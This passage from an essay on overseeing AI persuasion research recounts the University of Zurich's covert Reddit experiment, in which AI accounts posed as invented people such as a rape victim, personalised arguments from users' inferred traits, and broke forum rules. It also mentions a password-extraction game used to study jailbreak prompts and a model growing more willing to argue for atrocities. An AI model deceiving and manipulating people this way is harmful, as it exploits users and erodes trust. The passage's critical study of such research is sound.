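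The possible harm also differs, because an escaped virus can infect people without anyone's help, while a leaked persuasion model does nothing until someone runs it, finds people for it to talk to and gets them to respond. This is a good reason for lighter oversight of persuasion research. The lesson that transfers best from biology is to review a risky project early, while the researchers can still change it.

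### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. For some comments, one model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their past posts, and another used these guesses to personalise its argument. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In their instructions to the AI, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

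A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024 and warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

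The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that the study would not have worked if users had known. They said a person had checked every comment before posting it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. On 26 April, they told the forum's users about the experiment, and many were angry that researchers had experimented on them.

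Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but had declined to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. After the public reaction, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised stricter reviews, in which researchers would consult online communities before experimenting on them.

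Kowal and colleagues point out that the study raised severe ethical concerns even though it avoided subjects such as incitement to crime. Users may have shared painful experiences with accounts whose own stories were invented. Even people who never spoke to the accounts had less reason to believe that personal stories on the forum were real.

A good argument against publishing is that a paper would have rewarded the researchers for ignoring the rules and encouraged others to apologise afterwards instead of asking permission first. The argument for publishing is that the harm had already happened, and suppressing the results would waste the only useful thing to come from it.

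The decision not to publish did not keep the findings secret, because a draft summary had already circulated. It reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Linch and others still cite the experiment, but other researchers have no full published paper to examine. The decision also did little to prevent misuse, since the basic method was to give a chatbot instructions and a person's old posts. It was mainly useful as a warning to other researchers.

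Researchers can study similar questions without deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Dönmez and Falenska used r/ChangeMyView posts from before 2016. For 100 of these, they showed paid volunteers a human reply that had changed the original poster's mind and a reply written by GPT-3.5. In 83% of cases, the volunteers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. This method is much safer but gives weaker evidence, because the volunteers were guessing what would persuade someone else. Velez and colleagues got closer to real use by hiding persuasive instructions in a chatbot that people had signed up to use for research. These people had agreed to take part, though they did not know about the instructions.

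### Openness and review before a project starts

The case for openness is that outsiders find things developers miss or don't mention. Outsiders discovered that Gemini 3 Pro had become more willing to argue for atrocities, and they raised doubts about Google's conclusion that it was no more effective at manipulation. If only a few companies can study the most persuasive models, everyone else has to trust their accounts. Defenders outside those companies, who may already have fewer resources than attackers, also have less to work with.

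Openness matters most when a result will affect an important decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes light requirements for exploratory work and the full set of checks for claims that will inform AI deployment or governance. This is sensible, but claims about the most dangerous models will often need the most checking, and researchers will have the most reason to restrict access to those models. Sharing the evidence with vetted replicators is a reasonable compromise, provided the developer doesn't choose only friendly ones.

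The argument for reviewing projects before they start is that decisions about publication come too late to prevent some harms. Once a persuasive model exists, someone can steal it, and researchers who have spent months on it have a strong reason to publish. An early reviewer can suggest prompting a model instead of training one, or choosing a harmless task. Schwarzer and Niekum chose a harmless task themselves. To study how users get models to break their rules, they invented a game in which the model must not reveal a password. Their attack prompts would be of little use to anyone trying to cause serious harm.

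Early review also has drawbacks. Reviewers can't always predict what a project will discover, and a slow process is a serious problem when companies release new models every few months. Strict rules at universities could also move the work to companies, where outsiders see less of it. Rules that covered every study of persuasion would delay many harmless ones, such as surveys and analyses of old debates. A narrower rule could cover projects that train a model to be more persuasive, collect detailed records of what changes people's minds, or experiment on people without their consent.

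The Zurich case shows that such a review needs some authority. The committee recognised the main problems but could not require the researchers to fix them, and the moderators' account suggests that nobody made the researchers go back to the committee when their plan changed. A useful review would also need to cover whether a fraud group could use the study's data, not just the risks to the volunteers.
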